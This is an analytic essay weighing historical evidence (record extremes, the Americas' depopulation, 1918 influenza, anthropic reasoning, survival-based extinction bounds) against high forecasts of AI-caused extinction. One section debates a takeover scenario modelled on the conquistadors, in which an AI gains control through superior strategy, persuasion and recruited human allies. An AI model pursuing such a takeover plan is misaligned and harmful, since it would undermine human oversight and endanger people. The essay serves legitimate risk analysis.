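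Heat records are poor evidence for the formulas above, because the climate is changing. *Increasing probability of record-shattering climate extremes* (2021), by Erich Fischer and colleagues, concludes from climate models that extremes that beat old records by very large margins would be nearly impossible without warming. Their probability depends on how fast the planet warms, not on how warm it already is. Fischer compared the climate to an athlete on steroids, who suddenly beats old records by a wide margin, in an interview for Tandon's *Climate change will drive rise in ‘record-shattering’ heat extremes* (2021). New records in long-established sports are otherwise rare and usually tiny improvements.

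The famous cases are also a biased sample, because researchers write about the river that carried four times its old maximum and rarely about rivers that stayed below theirs. These cases prove that a past maximum can be exceeded, but only systematic counts, such as the one for American rivers, can show how often that happens.

### The Fukushima sea wall and the world wars

The earthquake off Tohoku on 11 March 2011 had a magnitude of 9.0. Bookforum's *The Uncertainty of Risk*, a review of Taleb's book, calls it the greatest ever to hit Japan and says that engineers built the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant to survive only a moderate tsunami. The original design assumed a wave of 3.1 metres, the height a tsunami from Chile had reached at a nearby port in 1960. The plant's owner later raised the figure to about 6 metres. In 2011 the water reached around 14 or 15 metres, more than four times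 the original assumption and more than twice the revised one.

A longer series of observations would have been a better guide. Geologists had already found sand that a tsunami in the year 869 had carried far inland on the plain around Sendai, north of the plant. The engineers' maximum was low partly because the observations behind it covered only a few decades, and the formula *m*/(*n* + *m*) gives a high chance of a new record when *n* is that small. Records of disasters go back much further, so the formula gives a much lower chance of surpassing the Black Death.

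The two world wars are the closest parallel for deaths. The First World War killed between 8 and 9 million combatants, nearly 30 times as many as any earlier war between states since 1816. The Second World War killed about twice as many combatants as the first and, with civilians included, three to four times as large a share of humanity. In 1938, the First World War's death toll would therefore have been a poor upper bound for future wars.

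These jumps look larger or smaller depending on where the series starts and what it includes. The count that starts in 1816 leaves out civil wars, including the Taiping war, which killed a larger share of humanity than the First World War did. It also matters whether the series measures deaths or death fractions, because population growth makes records in absolute numbers easier to break, as *On the records* (2017) notes for records in general. The Second World War may have killed more people than any earlier war, but the maximum death fraction has not risen since the fourteenth century.

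The wars still show that a death toll can exceed the previous one of its kind by a large factor. If the Black Death killed between 10 and 20 percent of humanity, a disaster that killed everyone would be five to ten times as large. The Rhine floods and the tsunami exceeded the old maximum, or the height engineers had planned for, by a factor of about four. However, a flood can grow to several times its old maximum without meeting any limit, while a death toll close to 100 percent would have to include even the people hardest to reach.

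### From a new record to ten percent

Sceptics who treat the worst past disaster as a ceiling are wrong on their own data. If past disasters are a fair guide, there is a 4 to 13 percent chance that a disaster before 2100 will kill a larger share of humanity than any in that data. At α = 1, half of such disasters would kill at least twice the previous maximum share. Even someone who thinks extinction very unlikely has to take seriously a disaster that kills a fifth or even two-fifths of humanity.

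The same formulas give little support to double-digit estimates. With the 500-year series, about three in four new records would have to kill everyone for the chance of extinction to reach 10 percent. That would require an exponent of about 0.12, at which a disaster ten times as large is three quarters as likely. The fits to wars and epidemics described earlier all have much lighter tails. With the 2,000-year series, no exponent is low enough, because the chance of any new record is only 3.6 percent. These figures also cover every kind of disaster in the series, so the chance of extinction from AI alone would be smaller still.

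If the distribution shifts upward over time, as temperatures do in a warming climate, the yearly chance of a record does not fall toward zero as 1/*n* does. The chance is higher when the shift is faster relative to ordinary year-to-year variation. Someone who thinks AI is shifting the distribution of disasters upward may therefore give a probability well above 1 percent, but they need evidence about AI to show how fast the shift is, because it can't be measured from death tolls that predate AI.

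## Local populations that were almost wiped out

The argument from death tolls relies on deaths as a share of the world's population, which includes people the disaster never reached. Smallpox in sixteenth-century Mexico, for example, posed no new danger to anyone in China. But some of the populations that did encounter a new disease or enemy lost nearly everyone, a few within days. If those losses show what happens to people without defences, no disaster may have killed a large share of the world's population more because of distance than because humans are hard to kill, and distance protects people less than it used to.

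### The Americas after 1492

Nobody counted the people of the Americas before Europeans arrived, and epidemics often spread ahead of the explorers. *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019) gathers 119 published estimates for seven regions, which earlier scholars had based on tribute lists, army sizes, baptisms, ruined houses and traces of farming. The paper adds up the regional estimates in every possible combination. The median total is 60.5 million people, and half of the totals fall between 44.8 and 78.2 million.

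They found too few regional estimates for the years after 1600 to repeat the method, so they used the median of the published totals for the whole hemisphere, which was 6 million. That is 54.5 million below the original population of 60.5 million, a drop of 90 percent and a loss equal to about 11 percent of humanity at the time.

They included every earlier study without judging its quality, so their range reflects how much scholars disagree, but not how far all of them might be wrong. The next table gives the best-known rival estimates and the loss each implies if 6 million people remained in 1600.

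| Estimate | Population before contact | Loss by 1600 |
|---|---|---|
| Kroeber (1939) | 8.4 million | 29% |
| Clark (1967) | about 40 million | 85% |
| Denevan (1992) | 54 million | 89% |
| Koch and colleagues (2019) | 60.5 million | 90% |
| Dobyns (1966) | 112 million | 95% |

Alfred Kroeber's figure is so low because he largely ignored deaths between the first epidemics and the first colonial counts, while Henry Dobyns reached his much higher one by assuming that those deaths had removed more than 95 percent of the population nearly everywhere. The historian David Henige attacked the evidence for such high totals in *Numbers from Nowhere* (1998). For starting populations of 40 million or more, the choice of estimate barely changes the percentage lost, and the later count matters more. Published totals for the seventeenth century range from 4.5 to 14.4 million. With the highest, the loss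 that Koch and his colleagues calculate would fall to 76 percent.

A fall of 90 percent in a century is also not strictly a local death fraction, or deaths as a share of one region's population at the start. It measures how far births failed to replace the dead. David Jones (2003), in *Virgin Soils Revisited*, makes this point with the standard formula for steady decline,

P(*t*) = P(0) · e^(−*rt*).

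A population that shrinks by only 2.3 percent a year falls to about a tenth of its size after 100 years. A modest excess of deaths over births could therefore have caused the whole loss in some places, although Jones thinks others clearly suffered a sudden collapse.

Koch and his colleagues reach a similar total with a different method. A disease that is new to a population often kills about 30 percent of it, and at least eight major diseases arrived one after another. If each killed 30 percent of those still alive, and births never made up the losses, 0.7^8 of the population, or about 6 percent, would be left. Even the most famous epidemics killed far less than the whole population. Smallpox killed an estimated 30 to 50 percent of Mexico's Indigenous population in 1520. An epidemic of cocoliztli from 1545 to 1548 killed 80 percent on the highest estimate. If that is right, it is the closest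 any large population on record has come to quickly losing almost everyone, but the estimate depends on the same disputed colonial sources as the others.

Hispaniola, now shared by Haiti and the Dominican Republic, is the extreme case. The friar Bartolomé de las Casas reported 4 million inhabitants at contact, and modern estimates run from 60,000 to 8 million. The Spanish counted 60,000 in 1508. That would be a 98.5 percent loss from Las Casas's figure, not the 85 percent that Koch and colleagues give. A loss of 85 percent fits a starting population of 400,000, the middle of the range most scholars prefer for the Caribbean. Daniel Fernandes and colleagues (2021) concluded from ancient DNA that Hispaniola and Puerto Rico together had only tens of thousands of people before contact. That is hard to reconcile with the Spanish count, so either the genetic method gives too low a figure or the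 count was too high.

The collapse that followed is less doubtful. Jones cites a figure of 125 Indigenous people left by 1570. Even if the population started at 300,000, that is a loss of 99.96 percent. But the 125 were probably only the people officials still classed as Indians. Others had fled or had children with Spaniards and Africans, and many Dominicans and Puerto Ricans today have some Indigenous ancestry.

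### Germs, war and hunger

For decades, the usual explanation for these losses was that the diseases were new. The historian Alfred Crosby gave this explanation its standard form in 1976. He defined a virgin soil epidemic as one that strikes people with no previous contact with the disease, who are therefore "immunologically almost defenseless". Many later writers shortened this to the claim that American Indians had no immunity.

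Jones objects that the short version of this explanation mixes up three claims. One is that Indigenous Americans lacked genes that protected Europeans. Another is that they lacked the antibodies that Europeans acquired by catching smallpox or measles as children. The third is that hunger, overwork and flight weakened people who could otherwise have fought off the infections. Crosby himself had played down the role of genes and stressed the conditions in which people fell ill.

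The evidence for a large genetic weakness is poor. When smallpox returned to Iceland in 1707 after a long absence, it killed 36 percent of a European population in one year, by the figures Jones uses (Koch and his colleagues give 20 to 25 percent). The geneticist James Neel studied a measles outbreak among the Yanomami of Venezuela and Brazil in 1968 and found high mortality but no sign of inborn susceptibility.

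Lack of childhood exposure probably mattered. Smallpox and measles are more dangerous to adults than to school-age children, and if every adult in a village falls ill in the same week, nobody can nurse the sick or bring in the harvest. But related populations facing the same diseases could fare very differently. Much of Peru suffered severely, while the Huamanga region lost only 20 percent of its people between 1532 and 1570. Jones quotes an explanation based on high birth rates, remote mountain settlements, shrewd politics and luck.

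In *Beyond Germs*, a collection of essays on North America, Cameron, Kelton and Swedlund (2015) give more weight to genocide, forced labour and the displacement of whole communities. They argue that other scholars have widely exaggerated the impact of disease, and that enslavement and the seizure of land both caused epidemics and made them deadlier. In her review, *Devastation beyond germs*, the medical geographer Decker (2017) singles out Kelton's argument that colonial violence and war did more than smallpox to reduce the Cherokee population. She accepts that disease alone is too simple an explanation, but thinks the book would have been stronger with contributions from demographers, experts in infectious disease and Native scholars.

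Its evidence also comes mainly from what is now the United States, while Mexico and the Inca lands held roughly two thirds of the hemisphere's people. Even a complete revision of Cherokee history would therefore leave most of the loss unexplained. Jones still considers epidemics the main cause, because eyewitnesses from Quebec to Peru described them, sometimes in communities that colonists had hardly disturbed.

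Hispaniola is better evidence for the other side. The first documented smallpox epidemic there began in 1518, ten years after the count of 60,000. Other infections had arrived earlier, but by then the Spaniards had also spent years forcing people to dig for gold.

This dispute affects what the Americas can show about AI. If germs did nearly all the killing, the case resembles the Black Death in a population with fewer defences. If slavery, war and hunger were essential, it resembles a long encounter with a more powerful group, and people with double-digit estimates prefer that comparison. On the second reading, the Americas also show that a group can nearly wipe out a population without intending to kill everyone. Spanish landowners wanted labourers and the Crown wanted people who paid tribute, but most of those people died.

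### Pacific and Arctic epidemics

Island populations are easier to study because a ship usually brought the disease and missionaries or officials sometimes counted the survivors. Measles reached Fiji in 1875 and killed more than a fifth of the Indigenous population in four months. According to Jones, the virus spread down the political hierarchy at a series of meetings where leaders passed on news of a treaty with Britain. A hurricane worsened the crisis. A doctor who studied the outbreak blamed a lack of food and care, and saw no need to assume that Fijians were especially vulnerable.

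*Rapid mortality transition of Pacific Islands in the 19th century* (Penman, Gupta and Shanks, 2016) reports that Tahiti and the Marquesas each lost between 20 and 70 percent of their people in a single event and had no similar crash afterwards. In the Marquesas, smaller losses continued for much longer. Colonial counts there fell by about 90 percent, from perhaps 20,000 people in the 1840s to little more than 2,000 in the 1920s. The population before the first European ships came may have been several times the 1840s count.

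Penman and her colleagues asked whether the survivors' descendants were safer because natural selection had left only resistant people. They simulated three diseases that reach a community of 1,000, die out, and return 15 years later. Even without any genetic change, the simulated community could lose at least 20 percent of its people within three months in the first years and no more than 5 percent after the diseases returned. This happened most easily if a disease became less deadly as more people became immune to it, as it would if new cases were mostly children or if fewer people were ill at once.

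Reproducing a pattern in a model does not show what caused it, but other evidence supports the same explanation. The 1918 influenza did not reach some islands, including Niue. Decades later, these islands had deadly influenza epidemics from viruses that were not especially lethal elsewhere.

The 1918 pandemic is the best case for comparing populations, because much the same virus reached so many of them within three years. Ann Reid, Jeffery Taubenberger and colleagues (1999) found that a key gene of the virus was almost identical in samples from a woman buried in the permafrost at Brevig Mission, Alaska, and from two American soldiers who had died in army camps thousands of kilometres away.

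*Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* (McLeod, Baker and colleagues, 2008) collects most of the figures below. The figures for the two northern villages come from mission and government accounts.

| Population | Arrival of influenza | Local death fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Brevig Mission, Alaska | November 1918 | 90% of adults (72 of 80) |
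| Okak, Labrador | November 1918 | 78% (204 of 263) |
| Western Samoa | November 1918 | 19–22% |
| Tahiti | late 1918 | 19% |
| Fiji | late 1918 | 5% |
| New Zealand | October 1918 | 0.7% |
| Mainland Australia | January 1919 | 0.2% |
| Tasmania | August 1919 | 0.08% |
| American Samoa | 1920 | no recorded deaths |

The adults of Brevig Mission died within five days. At Okak, a supply ship brought influenza, and the few survivors abandoned the village. Reports from northern settlements describe families too ill to hunt or keep a fire going, so cold and hunger probably killed many people who would have survived influenza alone.

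The two Samoas were neighbours whose people shared a language and ancestry. Western Samoa, which New Zealand governed, let in a ship from Auckland with sick passengers. American Samoa's governor imposed a strict quarantine that kept influenza out until 1920, and officials then recorded no deaths from it among about 8,000 people. McLeod and colleagues do not know why places that delayed the virus lost so few people once it arrived, but it may have become milder over time. The difference between the two Samoas therefore came from the virus's later arrival rather than any greater resistance among American Samoans.

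New Zealand soldiers stationed in Western Samoa also caught influenza, but few of them died. The strain of the virus can't explain why Samoans there died at a higher rate than the soldiers, nor can ancestry explain why the death rates of the two Samoas differed. The remaining explanations are food, nursing and earlier exposure to influenza, but the sources aren't detailed enough to separate their effects.

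### Reach and lethality

These cases suggest splitting a world death fraction into two factors:

world death fraction = share of humanity in the places reached × local death fraction there.

The table applies this to four disasters. Its figure for the Black Death is the cautious total of 43 million deaths, on the assumption that the plague spared China.

| Event | Share of humanity reached | Local death fraction | World death fraction |
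|---|---|---|---|
| The Americas, 1492–1600 | 12% | 90% (net loss) | 11% |
| Black Death | 27% | 35% | 10% |
| Influenza, 1918–1920 | nearly 100% | 1–5% | 1–5% |
| COVID-19, 2020–2021 | nearly 100% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

People who reject the ceiling version of the argument can say that both factors have come close to 100 percent, though never in the same disaster. On this view, most of humanity was spared in the sixteenth century because most people lived on other continents. Airlines have since removed much of that protection. *Influenza surveillance in the Pacific Island countries and territories* notes that by 2009, commercial flights reached every Pacific country and territory except Tokelau and the Pitcairn Islands, which made timely quarantine unrealistic for most of them. Even during the 1918 influenza pandemic, most attempts at quarantine failed. *Back to the Future*, a review of the pandemic's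 lessons, explains that countries acted too late or let in infected people who did not yet have symptoms.

Sceptics can answer that the two factors work against each other. Penman and her colleagues argue that isolation made first contact so deadly, but isolated populations are by definition hard to reach and usually small. The networks that carry a disease to everyone also spread immunity, medicine and food. A danger that depends on its victims being isolated can't kill most of humanity, because most people aren't isolated. COVID-19, in the last row of the table, fits this answer. The virus was new to nearly everybody and reached nearly everybody, but it killed one person in 500.

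That is a good reason not to multiply the reach of influenza by the death fraction at Okak, but it applies only to infections. If an AI killed people in some other way, the death toll would not depend on their immune systems, and no population would have had earlier exposure. The trade-off between reach and lethality might then disappear, but the high death fractions of 1918 would no longer be evidence either, because they came from the same biology.

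Sceptics can also reply, without relying on biology, that some people nearly always survived, even in the worst cases. The same proportional loss as in the Americas would leave 800 million out of 8 billion people. The loss on Hispaniola would leave about 3 million if the island began with 300,000 people, and about 265,000 if it began with 3.8 million, the highest figure that Jones cites. Even 265,000 is more than 50 times the 2022 tournament's threshold for extinction.

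Some very small peoples did disappear. The Beothuk of Newfoundland, who probably never numbered more than a couple of thousand, disappeared as a people after colonists cut them off from the coast where they fished. Shanawdithit, the last Beothuk known to the colonists, died in 1829, though some Beothuk descendants may live among neighbouring peoples. Local survival also often depended on outside help, as when the survivors of Okak moved to other settlements. A disaster that struck every settlement at once would leave nobody to take survivors in, so the survival of some people in a village doesn't fully show that a species would survive.

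The speed of the losses also weakens the comparison. Brevig Mission lost most of its adults in days and Fiji lost a fifth of its people in months, but the large populations that fell by 90 percent did so over decades or a century. A forecast of extinction by 2100 requires losses as fast as those in Brevig Mission across populations as large as those of the Americas.

Anyone who searches through many small populations will find some with extreme death rates. Suppose an epidemic kills 5 percent of the people in a region of 1,000 villages, but five of the villages lose 90 percent, and those are the ones historians write about. The whole region would lose 90 percent only if the other 995 were hit as hard at the same time. The 1918 influenza killed 78 percent of the people at Okak but about a third of the Inuit in Labrador as a whole. Shishmaref, on the same stretch of Alaskan coast as Brevig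 Mission, reportedly posted guards on the trails and had no deaths.

This objection is strong against Okak and Brevig Mission but weak against the Americas, where the loss covered two continents and an eighth of humanity. The Americas show that a large and varied population, spread over every climate from the Arctic to the tropics, can shrink to a tenth of its size, but not that it can die out completely.

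### Cortés and Pizarro as precedents

In 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, cited the conquest of the Americas to argue that AI might take over the world without overwhelming strength. He was answering people who thought that taking over the world would require more power than everyone else combined.

His examples are Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Each began with a tiny share of the resources of the states he attacked, and Cortés knew almost nothing about Mexico when he landed. Cortés also had to defeat a Spanish force that had come to arrest him, and Pizarro's men fought a civil war among themselves.

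Kokotajlo attributes their success partly to better weapons but mainly to better strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned from earlier conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment and training could have taken Mexico. He infers that an AI might need only a modest advantage in planning and persuasion, and that it might rule through human allies who took its advice.

Critics replied that the conquerors won because disease had weakened their opponents. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, a textbook chapter, says that smallpox killed thousands in the Aztec capital and left its army dramatically weaker. According to a source that Koch and his colleagues cite, the Inca lands lost 30 to 50 percent of their people in the late 1520s, before Pizarro's main expedition arrived.

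Kokotajlo answered that disease did not help Albuquerque, and that even a 90 percent loss of strength would only mean that the conquerors beat a region 1,000 times their size instead of 10,000 times. A critic objected that a society stops functioning when it loses 90 percent of its people, so its strength falls by far more than 90 percent. Both sides used the wrong figure, because the 90 percent loss took a century. When Cortés and Pizarro fought, the losses were closer to a third or a half, which reduces Kokotajlo's ratio by a factor of no more than two. But epidemics on that scale could still kill rulers and start wars of succession, as happened in Peru. Kokotajlo at first limited his conclusion to times of chaos, but withdrew the limit after reading three histories of the conquests.

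Other critics think he underrates how much weapons mattered. One military historian thinks Native American military technology was thousands of years behind that of the farming societies of Europe and Asia. Horses may have mattered even more, since European infantry took centuries to learn how to stop a cavalry charge.

The most important objection is that the Spaniards had local allies. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* lists divisions within the empires among the causes of their fall, along with Spanish boldness, guns and horses. The historian Matthew Restall goes further in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), calling it a myth that a handful of Spaniards conquered the empires alone. Tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other cities fought beside Cortés because they wanted the Aztecs to lose. The ratio of 1 to 10,000 leaves out these allies.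 Kokotajlo can accept this, because he expects an AI to recruit one side against the other. But success then depends on divisions that happen to suit the invader, which some opponents will not have.

His list also leaves out failures, and he says that the conquistadors had few. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force sent to arrest Cortés, landed in Florida in 1528 and marched inland with about 300 men, four of whom eventually reached Mexico. The Mapuche of southern Chile kept the Spaniards out of most of their territory for more than two centuries. Small forces have sometimes conquered huge populations, which refutes the claim that they never can, but three successes don't show how often such attempts succeed.

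Conquest is still better evidence than disease about whether a hostile AI could be stopped, because conquerors, unlike viruses, can form alliances, take rulers hostage and learn from earlier campaigns. Pizarro seized the Inca ruler Atahualpa while an army of about 40,000 was camped nearby, took a vast ransom and then executed him. Atahualpa had good reason to think his army would protect him, just as sceptics have reason to expect armies and governments to stop a hostile AI before it controls much.

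None of the three conquerors tried to exterminate the people he ruled, and tens of millions of people in Latin America identify as Indigenous today. The conquests are relevant to whether AI could take control, but anyone who gives a double-digit probability of extinction also needs a reason to expect that nobody would survive its rule. Unlike the Spaniards, an AI with its own robots would not need its subjects' labour.

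## What survivors could and could not have observed

After influenza killed most of the people at Okak, the survivors and their neighbours could report what had happened, but nobody would be left to report a disaster that killed every human. Anyone who reads about the past must therefore live in a world where humanity has not died out, however likely extinction was. Some people who reject the argument from death tolls conclude that humanity's survival so far proves nothing. Their critics reply that it is evidence that the risk was low.

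### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) uses a simple model to show how survivors can be misled. ("Anthropic" here refers to the conditions under which observers exist, not to the AI company.) In the model, *P* is the probability that a certain catastrophe, such as a huge volcanic eruption, happens in a given period, and *Q* is the probability that humanity survives it. In the paper's example, *P* is 50 percent and *Q* is 10 percent.

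Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. The eruption happens on 500 of them and kills everyone on 450. Of the 550 planets that still have inhabitants, only 50 have had an eruption. The survivors on all these planets would together find a frequency of 1 in 11, or 9 percent, although the true figure is 50 percent. In general, the true probability is larger than the one survivors find by a factor of

(1 − *P* + *PQ*) / *Q*,

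which is 5.5 in this example. The factor grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero, so Ćirković and colleagues say that nobody should trust historical estimates for events that would certainly kill everyone. They call the histories that nobody could observe the anthropic shadow.

In 1983, Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that particle colliders could not trigger a collapse of the vacuum, which would destroy the Earth, because more energetic cosmic rays had struck the Earth and Moon for 4.5 billion years without doing so. Ćirković and colleagues do not find this reassuring, since nobody could have observed any other outcome. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, had already avoided this problem by using the date of Earth's formation as evidence. If such collapses were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early. Earth formed quite late,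 which implies that a collapse happens less than once in a billion years on average.

### Whether survival counts as evidence

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that two effects cancel out. Survivors tend to find fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest, but long survival is also more likely where the rate is low, and survivors should take that into account.

Suppose people know that *Q* is 10 percent and that their planet has survived 11 periods with one eruption. They are comparing two values of *P*, 1/2 and 1/11. Surviving all 11 periods is about 280 times as likely at the lower value. Among surviving planets, a history with exactly one eruption is about four times as likely at the higher value, which is the effect *Anthropic Shadow* describes. Combined, these two ratios favour the lower value by about 72 to 1. One head in 11 coin tosses would favour a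 1/11 chance of heads over a 1/2 chance by exactly the same ratio.

The match is exact because the probability of surviving *n* periods with *k* eruptions is proportional to

*P*^*k* · (1 − *P*)^(*n* − *k*) · *Q*^*k*.

The last term is the same for every value of *P*, so the danger of each eruption does not affect the comparison. The best estimate of *P* is still the observed frequency, *k*/*n*.

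An obvious objection to treating Earth's long survival as evidence is that people on Earth could not have observed anything else. Thomas answers by imagining Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. Jill would exist whatever happened on Earth, so she can clearly treat Earth's survival as evidence that eruptions are rare or mild. Jack knows the same facts about Earth's history, plus the fact that he is Jack, which does not seem to be evidence about volcanoes.

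The two sides therefore disagree about whether observers may count their own existence as evidence or must take it for granted and reason only from what else they find. In a comment on a forum post about the paper, Rose (2024), *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Trammell worked through a small example. The yearly risk of extinction is either 1/2 or 1/10, with equal probability, and the world lasts at most two years. Someone alive in the second year should lower the probability of the higher risk from 50 to 36 percent. Both standard theories of how to reason about one's place among observers give this result. One treats a person as a random draw from everyone who exists, and the other also makes worlds with more people more probable. The probability stays at 50 percent only for someone who fixes the date first and then considers only worlds where somebody is alive on that date. Trammell thought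 nobody held that view.

Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, noted that the two theories can disagree if there are other inhabited planets. With two planets and the same risks, the first theory gives 38.5 percent and the second 35.7 percent, both still well below 50 percent. Scott Alexander, who had been unsure about the paper, concluded that the shadow might exist if there are many planets and we accept strange assumptions about which observers to compare. A third commenter, Will Howard, described a game in which survivors seemed bound to underestimate their risk, but he withdrew his objection after simulating it.

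There is no general agreement on what one's own existence proves. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) supports the traditional view that one's existence is hardly any evidence about how common life is in the universe. But the full anthropic shadow requires an unusual assumption that Ćirković and colleagues do not defend, so Thomas's argument is stronger.

A similar dispute concerns past inventions. *AI risk and survivorship bias* argues that the investor Marc Andreessen and the AI researcher Yann LeCun compare AI only with feared technologies that turned out to be safe. An example from Thomas helps show when this criticism is fair. If a researcher seeks out ten 100-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet, their long lives are not evidence that the diet is healthy. If he randomly chose ten young people on the diet and all of them reached 100, that would be good evidence. Likewise,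 a list of technologies chosen because they proved safe is worthless as evidence, but a complete list of feared technologies would be informative, even though nobody could have compiled it after an extinction.

### Losses that would have left witnesses

Even if the anthropic shadow exists, it hides only disasters that leave no observers. A plague that killed 30, 50 or 80 percent of humanity in 1346 would have left between 90 and 315 million people alive. In the formula above, both *Q* and the factor are 1 for a disaster that humanity is certain to survive, so survivors would find the true frequency of such disasters. Different people would have been born afterwards, but they would still have had the documents and mass graves as evidence.

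No known disaster in written history killed 30 percent of humanity, even by Jacob Steinhardt's high estimate of the Black Death's toll. If disasters that kill part of humanity follow the same distribution as those that kill everyone, the lack of such large partial losses is also evidence about how likely extinction is.

Suppose that disasters of familiar kinds had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone by 2100, or about 1 in 700 per year, and that their frequency followed Steinhardt's 1/*r* rule. Disasters that killed at least 30 percent of humanity, but not everyone, would then happen about once every 300 years. On average, there would be six or seven in 2,000 years, with only a 0.13 percent chance of none. Since 1500, when documents are more complete, the average would be 1.7, with a 19 percent chance of none. The lack of any recorded disaster this large is therefore strong evidence against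 such a high risk if we trust that one would have left traces in earlier centuries, but only modest evidence if we rely on the records since 1500 alone.

Partial losses could still be hidden if they made extinction more likely later. A population that had lost 80 percent of its people might have died out in the next famine or war, before anyone could study its history. *Q* is then the chance that humanity recovers and survives to the present. The next table repeats the 2,000-year calculation for different values of *Q*, assuming that humanity survived, as the shadow argument requires.

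| Chance that a partial loss leads to extinction before the present | Largest factor by which survivors underestimate such losses | Losses they should expect to find | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 6.6 | 0.13% |
| 10% | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.25% |
| 50% | 2 | 3.3 | 3.6% |
| 90% | 10 | 0.7 | 51% |

The absence of partial losses is still strong evidence unless most such losses lead to extinction within a few centuries, which seems unlikely. An 80 percent loss in 1346 would have left 600 times as many people as the highest estimate of the Neanderthal population, and the Indigenous population of the Americas survived a loss of about 90 percent. If Thomas is right, the evidence is stronger than the lower rows suggest, because survivors can also count their own survival as evidence.

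None of this applies to a danger that kills either everyone or nobody, such as vacuum decay, because it would never cause a partial loss.

### How long humans have survived

Written history covers only a small part of the human past. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the whole human past to estimate how high the risk of extinction from natural causes could be. They assumed a constant yearly risk μ, which gives a species an e^(−μ*t*) chance of surviving *t* years.

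*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. The chance of surviving that long would have been 10 percent if the yearly risk of extinction were 1 in 87,000, and about one in a million if it were 1 in 14,000. If the species is older than 200,000 years, the upper limits on the yearly risk are lower.

| Starting point | Years survived | Yearly risk that gives a 10% chance of surviving | Yearly risk that gives a one-in-a-million chance |
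|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Fossil in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Even the weakest limit, 1 in 14,000 per year, allows only about a 0.5 percent chance of natural extinction by 2100. The limit of 1 in 87,000 allows less than 0.1 percent.

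These figures can also be used to test the curves that analysts have fitted to death tolls. Extending Steinhardt's rule to 100 percent gives one extinction in 5,000 years. At that rate, humanity's chance of surviving for 200,000 years would have been about 4 in 10^18, so the extended rule cannot describe most of the human past. It might still describe the period since people began to live in cities and fight with large armies, because a species that faced this risk for only 5,000 years would have a 37 percent chance of surviving.

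### Checks against other species and disasters

The survival of one species could be luck, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compared their limits with evidence that does not depend on human survival. Most estimates for mammals fall between 0.02 and 1.8 extinctions per species per million years. The top of that range is a yearly risk of about 1 in 560,000. Hominin species typically lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. Their extinction rate was therefore higher than that of many mammals but well below the limit of 1 in 87,000 a year.

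The great natural disasters are also too rare to contradict the limits, with the possible exception of very large volcanic eruptions. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres wide strike about once in 6 million years. Geologists have identified 18 mass extinctions in the past 541 million years, or one every 30 million years. But one estimate puts eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material at one every 17,000 years. That rate is above the limit of 1 in 87,000. It is slightly below the limit of 1 in 14,000, though Snyder-Beattie and colleagues write that it exceeds it. The eruptions are compatible with both limits if most of them leave many people alive, as the far larger eruption of Toba did.

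They also checked whether a selection effect could have distorted the survival time. Only a species that has developed science can date its fossils. If developing science always took nearly 200,000 years, every species able to date its fossils would find that it had survived a long time, however dangerous its world was.

"An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" models the arrival of science as a single chance event, an event that becomes more likely over time, a series of steps, or something that takes a fixed amount of time. With a single chance event, the upper limits on the yearly probability of natural extinction change by less than a factor of two, even if science normally takes billions of years to appear. The limit of 1 in 87,000 rises to about 1 in 53,000, and the limit of 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000. The change is small because a species in a very dangerous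 world would develop science unusually early or not at all. If species typically died out after 1,000 years, the few that developed science would usually find a past of about 1,000 years, not 200,000.

The distortion becomes severe only if science almost never develops early, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider implausible. If extinctions came once in 10,000 years on average, surviving for 200,000 years would have a probability of about 1 in 500 million. Anyone who accepts that something so unlikely happened should also allow that science could have developed unusually early. They add that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa by 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so human culture does not seem to develop on a fixed schedule.

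Thomas thinks the correction is unnecessary. The models take it as given that humans developed science, but he argues that surviving long enough to do so is itself evidence of a low risk. When he includes that evidence, he gets the original limits back. For the single-event model, the two sides' limits differ by less than a factor of two.

### Natural causes and new technologies

The limits apply only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen since humans first appeared. Humans survived 200,000 years of eruptions, asteroids and natural disease, but they spent almost none of that time with nuclear weapons and none of it with advanced AI. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore exclude new technologies and warn against dismissing future risks from biotechnology or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's.

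They suspect that the risks people create are larger than the natural ones. John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". If only one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk in 1962 would have been more than four times their limit of 1 in 14,000 for natural risk. The one in a thousand is an assumption for illustration, but it shows how easily a new danger could exceed the natural risk.

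The limits can still show how much of an estimate has to come from new causes. For a natural disease to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone each year, modern conditions such as air travel would have to have made it between 14 and 870 times as dangerous. A 10 percent chance of extinction by 2100 implies a yearly risk about 20 times the limit of 1 in 14,000. At least 95 percent of that risk would have to come from causes that earlier humans did not face, which is what people with double-digit estimates for AI already believe.

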